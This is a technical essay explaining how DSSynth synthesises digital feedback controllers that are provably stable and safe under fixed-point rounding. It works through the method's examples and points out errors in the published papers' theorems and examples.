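# DSSynth: Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers by Alessandro Abate, Daniel Kroening and Colleagues

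## Controlling a physical system with rounded numbers

DSSynth, short for Digital-System Synthesizer, is software that designs digital controllers and produces a proof that they work. A digital controller is a small program on a chip. At regular intervals, it reads measurements from a physical system and sends back a command to keep the system near a chosen condition, such as a car at its set speed or a satellite at its set angle. Engineers have long known how to compute controllers that work in exact arithmetic, but a chip rounds its numbers, and the rounding can make such a controller fail. DSSynth therefore searches only among controllers that the chip can represent, and its proof is intended to cover the rounding as well.

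Four papers describe the work. *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues, 2016), presented at the hybrid-systems conference HSCC in 2017, generates stabilising controllers for plants, the physical systems being controlled. It represents plants as transfer functions, ratios of polynomials that relate input to output without describing the internal state. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017), presented later that year at the verification conference CAV, uses state-space models, which list the internal variables and the matrices that update them. This let the group also require that every internal variable stay within a given range. *DSSynth* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues), a tool paper for the software-engineering conference ASE 2017, presents a toolbox that implements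 the methods in MATLAB, a program in which many engineers model their plants. *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) extends the CAV paper for the journal Acta Informatica and adds controllers that compute in floating point, where each number has its own exponent.

DSSynth's authors had different specialties. Alessandro Abate works on mathematical models of physical systems and is Professor of Verification and Control at the University of Oxford (Oxford, *Alessandro Abate*). Daniel Kroening maintains CBMC, a checker for C programs. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes how CBMC translates a program into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some run, up to a fixed length, breaks a stated condition. The translation is exact to the bit, so the formula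 contains the same rounding as the program. Cristina David's specialty was program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification, and the Royal Society gave her a fellowship on that subject (Oxford, *Cristina David awarded prestigious University Fellowship by the Royal Society*). Lucas Cordeiro and Iury Bessa had already spent some years checking digital controllers for rounding faults.

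### The closed loop

A sensor measures the plant, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns the measurement into a number with finitely many digits. The controller multiplies that number by stored constants to get a command. A digital-to-analogue converter turns the command into a physical signal, such as a voltage, and holds it steady until the next command arrives. The plant responds, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats. The plant and controller together form the closed loop.

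Physics usually describes the plant by a differential equation in continuous time. The controller acts only at the sampling instants, so the group first converts the equation into a rule that leads from one instant to the next:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

Here x(k) is the list of state variables at step k, such as the position and speed of a cart, and u(k) is the command. The matrix A describes what the plant does by itself during one sampling interval, and B describes the effect of the command. The conversion is exact at the sampling instants if the two converters act at the same moment and the command stays constant in between.

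The controller computes its command as u(k) = −K x(k), where K, the gain matrix, holds the constants that the designer has to choose. Substituting this into the plant's rule gives

x(k+1) = (A − BK) x(k) = M x(k)

and after k steps the state is M multiplied by itself k times, applied to the starting state. The whole behaviour of the loop, as long as the arithmetic is exact, sits in the closed-loop matrix M. Three assumptions stand behind the formula. The plant is linear, the sensors measure every state variable, and the target is zero, so that x measures the deviation from where the plant ought to be.

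### A stable loop can be unsafe

A loop is stable if its state settles towards the resting point from wherever it starts. For a linear system this comes down to the eigenvalues of M, the factors by which M stretches or shrinks the state along its characteristic directions: all of them must have absolute value below one. (Complex eigenvalues stand for rotation combined with stretching, and the same limit applies.)

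Safety is a separate requirement. In the journal version, Abate and colleagues define it as keeping each state variable between its lower and upper bounds at every time step, indefinitely. They also bound the starting states and the command, since a real motor can deliver only limited force. In their tests, every variable starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and must stay between −1.5 and 1.5. The definition covers only the sampled values, so it does not limit the plant's state between samples.

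With a single state variable and exact arithmetic, a stable loop shrinks the state at every step, so stability is usually enough to keep the state inside the permitted box. With two variables, a stable loop can leave the box. For example, a loop in which the new x₁ is 0.5 x₁ + 3 x₂ and the new x₂ is 0.4 x₂ is stable, because its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.4. If both variables start at 0.5, x₁ is 1.75 after one step, which is outside the box. It then falls to 1.475 and to about 0.98 on its way to zero. x₁ rises at first because x₂ adds to it before decaying. Abate and colleagues mention oscillating loops as the typical case, but this loop overshoots without oscillating.

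Abate, Kroening and colleagues also write that a safe linear loop is necessarily stable. This is slightly too strong, because a loop with M equal to 1 leaves the state where it began, so it stays safe forever but does not settle to zero. The exception matters little in practice, since requiring stability rules out only a few borderline controllers.

### What fixed-point numbers do to the loop

Cheap processors usually store numbers in fixed point. A format (I,F) reserves I bits for the integer part, normally including the sign, and F bits for the fraction, so neighbouring values are 2^−F apart. The format (8,8), which the group used in most of its tests on state-space models, runs from −128 to just under 128 in steps of 1/256. A result outside the range overflows and, depending on the processor, sticks at the largest value or wraps round to the other end. If a result falls between two neighbouring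 values, the processor rounds it to one of them, which is called quantisation.

A one-variable example shows the damage rounding can do. Let the plant be x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k) + u(k), whose state grows by 10% at every step without control, and let the controller be u(k) = −K x(k) with K = 0.11. The closed loop multiplies the state by 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99 at every step, so it is barely stable. Now suppose K is stored on a chip with limited precision.

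| How the chip stores K = 0.11 | Stored value | Loop factor | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 0.11 | 0.99 | shrinks |
| 8 fractional bits, truncated | 28/256 = 0.109375 | 0.990625 | shrinks |
| 3 fractional bits, truncated | 0 | 1.1 | grows |
| 3 fractional bits, rounded to nearest | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.975 | shrinks |

With three fractional bits, the available values are multiples of 1/8. Truncation rounds down to zero, so the controller does nothing. Rounding to the nearest value would, by luck, have kept this design working and even improved it. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the number of bits alone whether the loop is stable.

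Chaves, Bessa and colleagues (2017) give a real case of the same kind in *Verifying Digital Systems with MATLAB*. They checked the poles of a motor controller, which are the roots of its transfer function's denominator and play the same role as eigenvalues. In the format (2,13), the largest pole is 0.9629 and the controller is stable. In (12,3), which has the same total number of bits, the largest pole is 1.3090 and the controller is unstable. The published poles for (12,3) match those obtained by rounding each denominator coefficient down to a multiple of one eighth, which turns −1.97, 1.033 and −0.0607 into −2, 1 and −0.125.

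Even when K is stored accurately, the chip still rounds the state it reads. In the example with eight fractional bits, the controller reads every positive state below 1/256 as zero and applies no correction, so the state again grows by a tenth per step. The state never settles at zero unless it starts at exactly zero.

Rounding the product Kx is worse. If the chip also truncates the product to eight fractional bits, the command stays zero for every positive state below 10/256, or about 0.04. Larger states do not shrink even that far. A state that starts at 1 shrinks to about 0.39, then moves back and forth between 0.391 and 0.395. It stops there because a loop factor of 0.9906 shrinks the state by less than one per cent per step. At 0.39 that is about 0.0037, while truncating the product can remove up to 0.0039 from the command. If the chip kept the product at full length and truncated only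 K and the state, the same run would end near 0.04.

By the strict definition, the loop with eight fractional bits is not stable, although its factor is below one. It may still be acceptable, because a state that hovers at 0.39 is well inside a box that reaches to 1.5. Abate and colleagues accept this in the journal version, where they expect a rounded loop to converge to a neighbourhood of the resting point and require stability only as a step towards safety. Their program first discards values of K that fail the eigenvalue condition, which assumes exact arithmetic, and then checks that the state stays inside the box with rounding included.

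### What earlier methods left out

Classical control design computes K with real numbers and leaves the rounding to whoever programs the chip. Engineers usually relied on simulation to catch the resulting faults. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers* (Bessa, Abreu and colleagues, 2014) explained that simulation often misses them because most tools compute in floating point, where fixed-point faults don't appear, and the tools that imitate fixed point try only some of the possible inputs. In one of the paper's cases, a controller used the format (4,11), whose range ends just below 8, and five inputs close to plus or minus 6 drove its output to 12.1. A simulation would have shown this overflow only if an engineer had guessed that sequence. The paper's model checker found the sequence by searching all input sequences up to a given length.

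This line of work grew into a tool called DSVerifier. Monteiro (2016) extended it to state-space models in *Bounded Model Checking of State-Space Digital Systems* and ran it on 25 systems from the literature, all of them stable as designed, at 8, 16 and 32 bits. Some of them lost properties that they had before rounding, and lower precision made them more sensitive. But DSVerifier can only check a finished controller, so when the check fails, the engineer receives an example of the failure, changes the number format or the design, and tries again.

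Abate and colleagues identify this gap in the HSCC paper, where they write that earlier research had mostly verified given controllers, and that no existing technique automatically synthesised fixed-point controllers while accounting for finite word length. The second claim is too strong. Their own survey of related work cites a 2009 method by Wu and colleagues that chooses a digital controller's parameters so that the loop is stable by design under finite precision. In the journal version they also discuss Pessoa, a tool that replaces the plant with a finite-state machine and synthesises a controller for that. They concede that such an approach could in principle account for the same errors, though probably not for large plants. In the toolbox paper they make a narrower, more defensible claim, that they knew of no MATLAB toolbox that synthesised controllers while considering sampling, quantisation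 and rounded arithmetic together.

The HSCC paper's example of this danger is also weaker than it looks. The paper rounds the coefficients of a published cruise-control design to 16 fractional bits and reports that the closed loop has become unstable. With the coefficients as printed, though, the characteristic polynomial has a pair of roots with absolute value of about 1.04, so the loop is unstable before any rounding and the 16-bit format did not cause the instability. The motor controller that Chaves and colleagues checked is better evidence that a number format alone can determine whether a controller is stable.

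## Proposing controllers and searching for counterexamples

DSSynth automates the redesign that DSVerifier leaves to the engineer. For a state-space plant, it must find a gain matrix K that makes the loop meet its specification from every allowed starting state. The solver behind CBMC cannot do this in one step, because it decides whether some set of values satisfies a formula, not whether a single K works for all starting states.

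Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) splits the task into two questions that a solver can answer. One program, the proposer, keeps a finite list of test cases and looks for a K that meets the specification on all of them. A second program, the verifier, looks for an allowed case in which this K fails the specification. If none exists, K is the solution. Otherwise, the proposer adds the failing case to its list and searches again.

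Suppose the plant is x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k), where a can be anything from 0.9 to 1.3, and the controller is u(k) = −K x(k), where K must be a multiple of 1/8. The loop is stable if a − K lies between −1 and 1. The proposer starts with K = 0, and the verifier finds that the loop is unstable for a = 1.3. K must now lie between 0.3 and 2.3, and the proposer might pick 2.25. This fails for a = 0.9, where the loop factor a − K is −1.35. To work for both values of a, K must lie between 0.3 and 1.9. If the proposer picks 0.5, the loop factor is between 0.4 and 0.8 for every allowed a, so the verifier finds no more counterexamples and the search ends after two test cases with a K that works for the whole range.

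In the journal version, Abate and colleagues note that the loop must end if the number of possible solutions is finite. The proposer can never return to a K that has failed, because the case that refuted it is on the list. In the format (8,8), each entry of K has 65,536 possible values, so the loop eventually ends with either a K that passes or a list that no K can satisfy. Three state variables give about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ candidates, so the method is practical only because one test case usually rules out a great many of them. The guarantee that the loop ends also assumes a fixed number format for the plant model and a fixed number of time steps. DSSynth increases these when a check fails, and in practice a time limit ends that outer search.

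CBMC is ordinarily used to find counterexamples, but it can also propose controllers, as the conference slides for *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* show. The program given to CBMC leaves K undetermined, assumes that the loop is stable and stays inside the box, and then asserts something false. Any run that reaches the false assertion satisfies all the assumptions, so CBMC's error report contains a suitable K.

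### Searching a family of plants

In the HSCC paper, the test cases are plants, not starting states. The controller is a transfer function, which computes each command from recent measurements and its own recent commands, and the unknowns are the coefficients that weight them. If the controller is Cn(z)/Cd(z) and the plant is Gn(z)/Gd(z), the closed loop is stable when all roots of the characteristic polynomial

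S(z) = Cn(z) Gn(z) + Cd(z) Gd(z)

have absolute value below one. This condition involves only coefficients, so the verifier doesn't need to step through time.

The verifier searches a family of plants because nobody knows a car's mass or a motor's friction exactly. Each plant coefficient may lie anywhere in a given interval, and the controller has to stabilise every combination of values. Bessa, Ismail and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Non-Fragile Stability Verification of Digital Control Systems with Uncertainty*, had already built this search into DSVerifier, which returns an unstable plant if it finds one. Their check computed with 32 fractional bits, and they noted that its own rounding could cause false alarms, although they saw none in their tests.

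DSSynth must also avoid the opposite error, declaring a controller stable when it isn't. The direct solution is to encode interval arithmetic in the solver's formula, so that every quantity has a lower and an upper bound and each operation rounds outwards. Abate and colleagues tried this and found it slow, so they split the verifier into two stages.

The first stage models the plant in fixed point, with a format at least as fine as the controller's, and uses the solver to search for a plant in the family that makes the loop unstable. This is fast, but rounding can hide an unstable plant. If the stage finds nothing, the second stage repeats the stability calculation for this one controller in interval arithmetic. DSSynth returns a controller that passes both stages. If the second stage fails, DSSynth gives the plant model more bits, discards the test cases because they came from a coarser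 model, and starts again. An error in the first stage can therefore waste time or eliminate a good candidate, but it cannot by itself make DSSynth accept a bad controller. The paper reports a speed-up of a hundredfold or more in most cases, but its run times confirm a gain that large in only five of the 23 tests.

### Jury's stability test

Both stages must decide whether all roots lie inside the unit circle. Jury's test does so without computing the roots, using only arithmetic on the coefficients, which suits a solver. For S(z) = a₀z^N + a₁z^(N−1) + … + a_N with a₀ positive, the loop is stable exactly when four conditions hold:

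- S(1) > 0
- (−1)^N S(−1) > 0
- |a_N| < a₀
- every leading entry in a table built from the coefficients is positive

To build the table, one takes the row of coefficients, subtracts a_N/a₀ times the same row reversed, drops the last entry, which is now zero, and repeats the step on the shorter row. For a cubic, the table adds only the requirement that a₀² − a₃² exceed |a₀a₂ − a₁a₃|. The third condition is necessary because a_N/a₀ is, apart from its sign, the product of all the roots, and if every root has magnitude below one, so does their product.

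The HSCC and journal papers reverse the inequality in the third condition, printing it as |a₀| < a_N, as does the earlier 2016 paper by Bessa and colleagues. All three also invert the ratio in the table, which would make the first entry of each new row zero, so no polynomial of degree three or more could pass. Teaching material such as NPTEL's *Module 3 : Stability analysis of discrete time systems* gives the correct inequality, with a fourth-order example in which |a₄| = 0.08 is below a₀ = 1. The errors are probably confined to the text, because DSSynth's controller in the next example passes the correct test and fails the printed one, and the group confirmed the stability of its HSCC controllers separately in MATLAB.

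### The cruise-control example

The HSCC paper demonstrates the method on a car's speed control with the plant

G(z) = 0.0264/(z − 0.9998)

In other words, every 0.2 seconds the new speed is 0.9998 times the old speed plus 0.0264 times the command. The paper compares DSSynth's result with a published controller,

C(z) = (2.72z² − 4.153z + 1.896)/(z² − 1.844z + 0.8496)

which it attributes to Wang, Garoche and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Analysis of Robustness at Model and Code Level*, a work on computing how much disturbance a control loop and its code can tolerate. This is the design whose instability the HSCC paper blames on rounding to 16 fractional bits.

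Multiplying out shows why the loop is unstable even before that rounding. The numerators contribute 0.071808z² − 0.109639z + 0.050054, and the denominators contribute z³ − 2.8438z² + 2.693231z − 0.849430. Their sum is

S(z) = z³ − 2.771992z² + 2.583592z − 0.799376

Its roots are about 0.742 and 1.015 ± 0.217i, and the complex pair has absolute value 1.038. The table below applies Jury's test to this polynomial and to the one for DSSynth's final controller.

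| Condition | Published controller | DSSynth's final controller |
|---|---|---|
| S(1) > 0 | 0.012 | 0.575 |
| −S(−1) > 0 | 7.155 | 2.060 |
| \|a₃\| < a₀ | 0.799 < 1 | 0.001 < 1.098 |
| a₀² − a₃² > \|a₀a₂ − a₁a₃\| | fails: 0.361 against 0.368 | 1.205 > 0.242 |
| Largest root (absolute value) | 1.038 | 0.45 |

The published design fails only the last condition, and narrowly, but rounding in the printed coefficients cannot explain the failure. The gap between the two sides of the condition is 0.0067. If every printed number in the plant and controller were off by half a unit in its last digit, all in the most favourable direction, the gap would change by less than 0.0003. Rounding to 16 fractional bits has an even smaller effect, since it changes each coefficient by less than 0.00002.

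A plot in the slides for the HSCC talk *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues, 2017) also shows the speed growing under the published controller, reaching about 10²⁸ after 350 seconds, or 1,750 steps. Since 1.038 to the power 1,750 is about 10²⁸, the unrounded coefficients are enough to explain the growth. The cause could be a misprint or a mismatch between plant and controller. The HSCC paper takes this plant from a textbook and lists a different cruise-control model under Wang and colleagues, so the controller may have been meant for that model.

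DSSynth's own run starts with a controller whose coefficients are all zero. S(z) is then zero everywhere and fails for any plant, so the first counterexample is simply some member of the family. With the plant modelled in the format (16,24), the verifier returns

0.026506/(1.000610z + 1.002838)

The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint for a minus. The proposer's next controller is supposed to stabilise this plant, and it does so only with the minus. That controller is

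(12.402664z² − 11.439667z + 0.596756)/(4.003906z² − 0.287949z + 0.015625)

The first stage finds no plant in the family that the controller fails to stabilise, but the interval stage cannot confirm that there is none. The loop is stable with the nominal plant, but its largest root is about 0.99, which leaves little room for error bounds.

DSSynth therefore moves to the format (20,28), clears the list and starts again from zero. The new counterexample is 0.026314/(0.999024z − 1.004785), a car that would slowly gain speed without any command. The proposer responds with

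(11.035202z² + 5.846100z + 4.901855)/(1.097901z² + 0.063110z + 0.128357)

and both stages accept it. With the nominal plant, the characteristic polynomial is 1.097901z³ − 0.743242z² + 0.219597z + 0.001078, whose largest root has absolute value 0.45.

The final controller also responds much faster than the first candidate. The slides plot its response over four seconds and the first candidate's over 150. But the specification doesn't require a fast response, so the solver could have returned another slow controller, as long as the interval check could confirm its stability.

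### Keeping the state inside the box

Safety requires more than a test on coefficients, because a stable loop can leave the box on its way to zero. The CAV paper, *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants*, gives two algorithms for this. The first follows the loop step by step, and its test cases are starting states:

1. The proposer looks for a K that passes Jury's test and keeps the state inside the box for k steps from the starting states on the list. At the outset the list holds one state.
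2. The verifier runs the loop for k steps from every corner of the box of starting states, with the controller's rounding included. For n state variables there are 2ⁿ corners, which are the worst cases if the arithmetic is exact. A corner from which the loop becomes unsafe joins the list.
3. Interval arithmetic checks whether rounding in the plant model could have hidden a violation. If the check fails, the plant model gets more bits.
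4. A last check computes the completeness threshold, a number of steps after which no new violation should occur. If k is smaller, the algorithm increases k and continues.

Jury's test in the first step discards controllers whose state grows so slowly that it is still inside the box after k steps.

The paper follows one run for a plant with three state variables, each starting between −0.5 and 0.5. From K = [0 0 0], the verifier finds a violation at the corner (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The proposer tries [0 0 0.00048828125], which fails at (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and then finds no K that satisfies both cases. The algorithm adds bits, clears the list and starts again from zero. (The paper gives the first plant format as 13 integer and 3 fractional bits. It also requires the plant's format to be at least as fine as the controller's, and 0.00048828125 is 1/2048, which takes 11 fractional bits. The two numbers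 may have been swapped.)

| K in the second round | Corner where the loop fails |
|---|---|
| [0 0 0] | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| [0 0.01171875 0.015625] | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| [0 0 −0.015625] | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| [0.01171875 −0.013671875 −0.013671875] | none |

In the second row, the proposer chose this K to be safe from (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5), yet it fails from the mirror image of that state. In a linear loop with exact arithmetic, mirrored starting states produce mirrored paths, so with symmetric bounds both are safe or both are unsafe. Rounding most likely caused the difference, since truncation always rounds down and so treats positive and negative values differently.

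### Enclosing all future states at once

The second algorithm avoids stepping through time. After k steps the state is Mᵏx(0), where M is the closed-loop matrix, so safety for unlimited time depends on all the powers of M. Abstract acceleration encloses these powers in a single set of matrices. Applying that set to the box of starting states and adding an allowance for rounding noise gives a region that contains every state the loop can reach. If this region lies inside the safe box, the loop is safe.

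The stable loop from the previous section that overshoots, with new x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 3x₂ and new x₂ = 0.4x₂, shows how the enclosure works and where it can mislead. After k steps, x₁ is

0.5ᵏ x₁(0) + 30(0.5ᵏ − 0.4ᵏ) x₂(0)

A crude enclosure bounds the two powers separately from the first step on, with 0.5ᵏ between 0 and 0.5 and 0.4ᵏ between 0 and 0.4. Treating these ranges as independent allows the factor in front of x₂(0) to reach 15. If both variables start between −0.5 and 0.5, the bound on x₁ is then 7.75. But the two powers shrink together, and their difference never exceeds 0.1. Adding this constraint lowers the factor to 3 and the bound on x₁ to 1.75, which the loop can reach after one step. If the safe limit were 2, the crude enclosure would raise a false alarm, while the refined one would prove the loop safe.

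The algorithm in the CAV paper uses this by starting with a simple enclosure and refining it only where necessary. Before the search, it uses the limit on the command to restrict K. For example, if every variable can start anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9 and the command must stay between −10 and 10, the absolute values of K's entries can add up to at most 11.1. The proposer then picks a K within these limits. If the enclosure leaves the box, the verifier finds a step and a starting state where this happens and refines the enclosure there. If the violation remains when no further refinement is possible, the algorithm rejects K.

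After a failure, the first algorithm only adds one more starting state for the proposer to consider. The second algorithm translates the violation into constraints on the eigenvalues of M. The eigenvalues determine the coefficients of M's characteristic polynomial, which depend on the entries of K, so the constraints can exclude many unsuitable controllers at once. The journal version describes only the first algorithm.

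The CAV paper's worked example of the second algorithm cannot be right as printed. All three state variables start between −0.9 and 0.9 and must stay between −0.92 and 0.92. In the printed matrices, the second variable's new value is twice the first's old value, and the command does not directly affect it. If the first variable starts at 0.9, the second is therefore 1.8 after one step, whatever the controller K is. Yet the paper reports that the first candidate fails only at steps 2 and 3 and that the next one, K = [0.23828125 −0.17578125 0.109375], is safe.

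## Whether the proofs survive rounding and unlimited time

A DSSynth proof has to cover every rounding error in the loop for unlimited time. No computer can check infinitely many steps, so both algorithms use mathematical arguments to derive a claim about all time from a finite calculation. Some of these arguments hold only in exact arithmetic, and one gives a wrong number even then.

### Where the errors arise

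The table lists the errors for a controller whose neighbouring values are q = 2^−F apart, and how the step-by-step algorithm deals with each.

| Source | Size of the error | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue-to-digital converter | up to q/2 if it rounds to nearest, just under q if it truncates | CBMC reproduces it bit by bit |
| Calculation of Kx | the error in x times K, plus up to q for each rounded product | CBMC reproduces it bit by bit |
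| Digital-to-analogue converter | none if it is at least as fine as the controller, otherwise up to half its own step | CBMC reproduces it bit by bit |
| Overflow | can be as large as the whole range | DSSynth checks that it does not occur |
| Finite-precision model of the plant | depends on the plant's format | interval arithmetic |

Storing K adds no rounding error, because DSSynth generates only values that the chip can store. Engineers who round a finished design need a separate bound on the error this adds. *Error-Bounded Fixed-Point Design of Super-Sample-Rate IIR Filters* (2026), for example, bounds how far rounding the coefficients can shift the polynomial roots of filters that control superconducting qubits.

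In the journal version, Abate and colleagues recompute the plant in double-precision intervals for the last row of the table. They apply the controller's fixed-point arithmetic to the lower and upper bounds separately. This is sound because truncation never reverses the order of two numbers, so the true value stays between the two results.

The abstraction-based algorithm has no individual steps to reproduce bit by bit, so it treats rounding as unknown noise. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* defines the noise at each step as ν₁ + ν₂ + ν₃, where

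- ν₁ lies between −q₁/2 and q₁/2 and stands for the analogue-to-digital converter,
- ν₂ lies between −q₂/2 and q₂/2 and stands for the digital-to-analogue converter,
- ν₃ lies between −q₃ and q₃, where q₃ is the largest truncation and rounding error in the command.

### A pendulum by hand

One example from the toolbox paper is small enough to prove safe without a computer. Abate and colleagues give a pendulum with two state variables:

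x₁(k+1) = −1.99991 x₁(k) − x₂(k) + 4u(k)

x₂(k+1) = x₁(k)

In the format (8,8), DSSynth found K = [−0.5898 −0.1914], which is −151/256 and −49/256. With this controller and exact arithmetic, the first line becomes

x₁(k+1) = 0.3595 x₁(k) − 0.2344 x₂(k)

If both variables lie between −1 and 1, the new x₁ is at most 0.3595 + 0.2344, or about 0.594, in absolute value.

Rounding adds little to this. The controller truncates two state values, each by less than 1/256, which changes the command by less than 0.78/256. It also truncates two products, which can add another 2/256. The plant multiplies the command by 4, so the total effect on x₁ is less than 0.044. The new x₁ therefore stays below 0.64, and the new x₂ is the old x₁, which was already between −1 and 1. So a state that starts in the box from −1 to 1 never leaves it, and both variables eventually settle to within about 0.11 of zero.

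The toolbox paper suggests a similar check in MATLAB, which multiplies the largest starting value by a norm of M. But the printed norm uses the largest column sum of M, and a box requires the largest row sum. For the pendulum the largest column sum is 1.36, so the check would fail to confirm a safe loop. It can also pass an unsafe one. If the new x₁ is 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ and the new x₂ is zero, both column sums are 0.6, yet the state (1, 1) moves to (1.2, 0), which is outside a box with limits of ±1.

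The pendulum also shows a problem with the noise formula in the CAV paper. As printed, the formula adds the noise directly to every state variable, although an error in the command reaches the state only through B. For the pendulum, this allows for an error of about 0.013 in x₁, less than a third of the 0.044 that truncation can cause. The proof needs the noise to be multiplied by B. The paper's appendix does this for the second converter's noise, so the main formula may be a slip.

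### Checking only the corners

The step-by-step algorithm runs the loop only from the corners of the box of starting states, which Abate and colleagues justify with a theorem. Every state in the box is a weighted average of the corners, and a linear loop preserves weighted averages. After any number of steps, the state is therefore the same weighted average of the states reached from the corners. If those states are all inside the safe box, their average is too.

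This is correct for exact arithmetic, but truncation is not linear. None of the counterexamples below comes from the DSSynth papers. Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k) with K = 1.5, in the format (8,8). The corners 0.5 and −0.5 both go to exactly zero and stay there. The state 0.499 is a weighted average of the corners, so if the arithmetic were linear it would also go to zero. But the controller truncates the state to 127/256 and the product to 190/256, so the next state is about 0.006.

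An error of 0.006 is harmless, but the same effect can cause a violation in a plant that responds strongly to its command. One example is the plant x(k+1) = 4x(k) + 512u(k) with K = 1/128. The loop factor is 4 − 512/128 = 0, so in exact arithmetic the state reaches zero in one step. This still happens from 0.5 and −0.5, where Kx is exactly ±1/256 and needs no rounding. From 0.499, Kx falls just short of 1/256, so the controller truncates it to zero and sends no command, and the state jumps to 1.996. This exceeds the journal version's bound of 1.5 after the start, even though 0.499 is within the starting bound of 0.5 and the runs from both corners are safe.

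The interval check doesn't close this gap by design, because it too starts from the corners and relies on the same theorem.

A noise margin does close it. Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, represent each rounding error as a separate unknown with a known bound and follow its effect through the program. For a linear loop, this splits the state into an exact part, for which the corners suffice, and a part caused by rounding. If e is the largest possible error in the command, the rounding part of the state is at most

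|B|e + |MB|e + |M²B|e + …

The exact paths from the corners must then stay inside the safe box by at least this margin. In the first example the margin is 0.01, which makes almost no difference. In the second it is about 2.02, more than the distance from zero to the limit, so the check rejects the controller.

### How many steps are enough

Checking k steps is enough only if nothing can go wrong later. In the journal version, Abate and colleagues argue that the state of a stable loop shrinks at every step along directions that belong to real eigenvalues. A pair of complex eigenvalues also makes the state rotate, so it can move away from zero along one axis while shrinking overall, but they argue that after a full turn it must be closer to zero than before. They therefore set the completeness threshold to the number of steps that the slowest-rotating pair needs for one full turn, or to zero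 if all eigenvalues are real.

This overlooks the kind of overshoot described earlier, in which two shrinking parts of the state nearly cancel at first and the state grows as the faster one fades. Consider

x₁(k+1) = 1.75 x₁(k) − 0.7578125 x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = x₁(k)

The eigenvalues are 0.963 and 0.787, both real and below one, so the published threshold is zero. From the corner (0.5, −0.5), x₁ rises to 1.254 and then to 1.815, beyond the limit of 1.5. It peaks at about 2.98 after nine steps and then declines.

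Controllers that DSSynth is allowed to propose can also produce such loops. For the toolbox paper's pendulum, K = [−240/256 −15/256], which DSSynth did not choose, gives real eigenvalues of 0.884 and 0.866. From the same corner, x₁ goes to 1.258 and then to 1.819.

Neither the journal version nor the CAV paper states how many steps the algorithm checks before it first computes the threshold. If it starts with ten, for example, it would catch both loops. The counterexamples therefore show that the theorem's threshold is wrong, but not that any controller in the papers is unsafe.

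The theorem is nearly right for a single pair of complex eigenvalues, since each turn repeats the previous one on a smaller scale. It is not exactly right because the samples may fall at different points of each turn. With more state variables, the parts can cancel at first, just as they do with real eigenvalues.

The theorem's weaker claim, that some finite threshold exists, is correct for a stable linear loop. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky (2023), in *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, give two ways to compute an upper bound on the threshold. The tighter one writes a high power of M as a linear combination of lower powers. Once the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most one, each later state is a weighted sum of earlier states and must stay in any symmetric box that contained them all. For the loop above, this happens after 62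 steps. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky also prove that the threshold is zero for a single state variable with symmetric bounds, so the journal version's number is correct in that case.

A simpler repair is to have the algorithm follow the corners of the starting box until all of them are back inside it at the same step. If no corner has left the safe box by then, none ever will, because from that point the loop only repeats runs the algorithm has already covered. For the loop above, the corners take 63 steps to return, and the check finds the violation at step two. With rounding, the corners must be inside the starting box by at least the noise margin.

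With either repair, slow loops take a lot of computation to check. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky point out that their bound grows as an eigenvalue approaches the unit circle, and faster sampling moves the eigenvalues toward it.

### Errors that change from step to step

The exact part of the state dies away in a stable loop, but the controller makes new rounding errors at every step. Abate and colleagues estimate their long-run effect by adding the largest one-step error δ each time:

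x(k+1) = M x(k) + BKδ

The contributions form a power series, and the state converges to (I − M)⁻¹BKδ, where I is the identity matrix. If this point lies inside the safe set, Abate, Kroening and colleagues conclude that the loop is safe.

The calculation assumes that the error is the same at every step. In the loop x(k+1) = −0.9x(k) + e(k), a constant error e brings the state to e/1.9, or about 0.53e. But if the error alternates between e and −e, each new error has the same sign as what remains of the earlier ones, and the state grows to 10e in magnitude. Finding the worst case therefore requires knowing how the error can vary over time as well as how large it can get.

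Truncation errors all have the same sign, which limits the possible patterns somewhat, but they can still vary between zero and a full step q. Their average, q/2, contributes 0.26q, and the variation around it contributes up to 5q. The total can reach about 5.3q, while the constant-error formula gives 0.53q.

How much this matters depends on the loop. For the pendulum controller above, the long-run effect of a constant error in x₁ is 1.14 times the error's size, and that of the worst error pattern is about 1.65 times. The gap is large for loops with eigenvalues near the unit circle, especially negative or complex ones.

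A better method than the constant-error formula existed by the time DSSynth appeared. *Synthesis of Minimal Error Control Software* (Majumdar, Saha and Zamani, 2012) bounded the long-run state by the loop's largest gain over all frequencies, whereas the constant-error formula uses only the gain at frequency zero. For the loop with factor −0.9, the largest gain is 10, which is the correct value. Even the largest gain can be too small for a loop that oscillates, because a square wave can drive a resonance up to 27 per cent harder than a sine wave of the same height.

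The safe choice is to add up the absolute values of all later effects of a single error, as the noise margin does. *Applying the Z-transform for the static analysis of floating-point numerical filters* (2007) uses such sums to bound the errors that circulate in a filter's feedback. For a filter with a complex pair of poles of size r and angle θ, *Extending the PZT bandwidth of an optical interferometer by suppressing resonance* (2019) gives a simple, pessimistic bound of one rounding step divided by |sin θ|(1 − r). With r = 0.9 and θ = 30°, the bound is 20 rounding steps.

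### What abstract acceleration avoids

The abstraction-based algorithm needs neither the corner theorem nor the completeness threshold, so it avoids both problems as long as the noise set is large enough.

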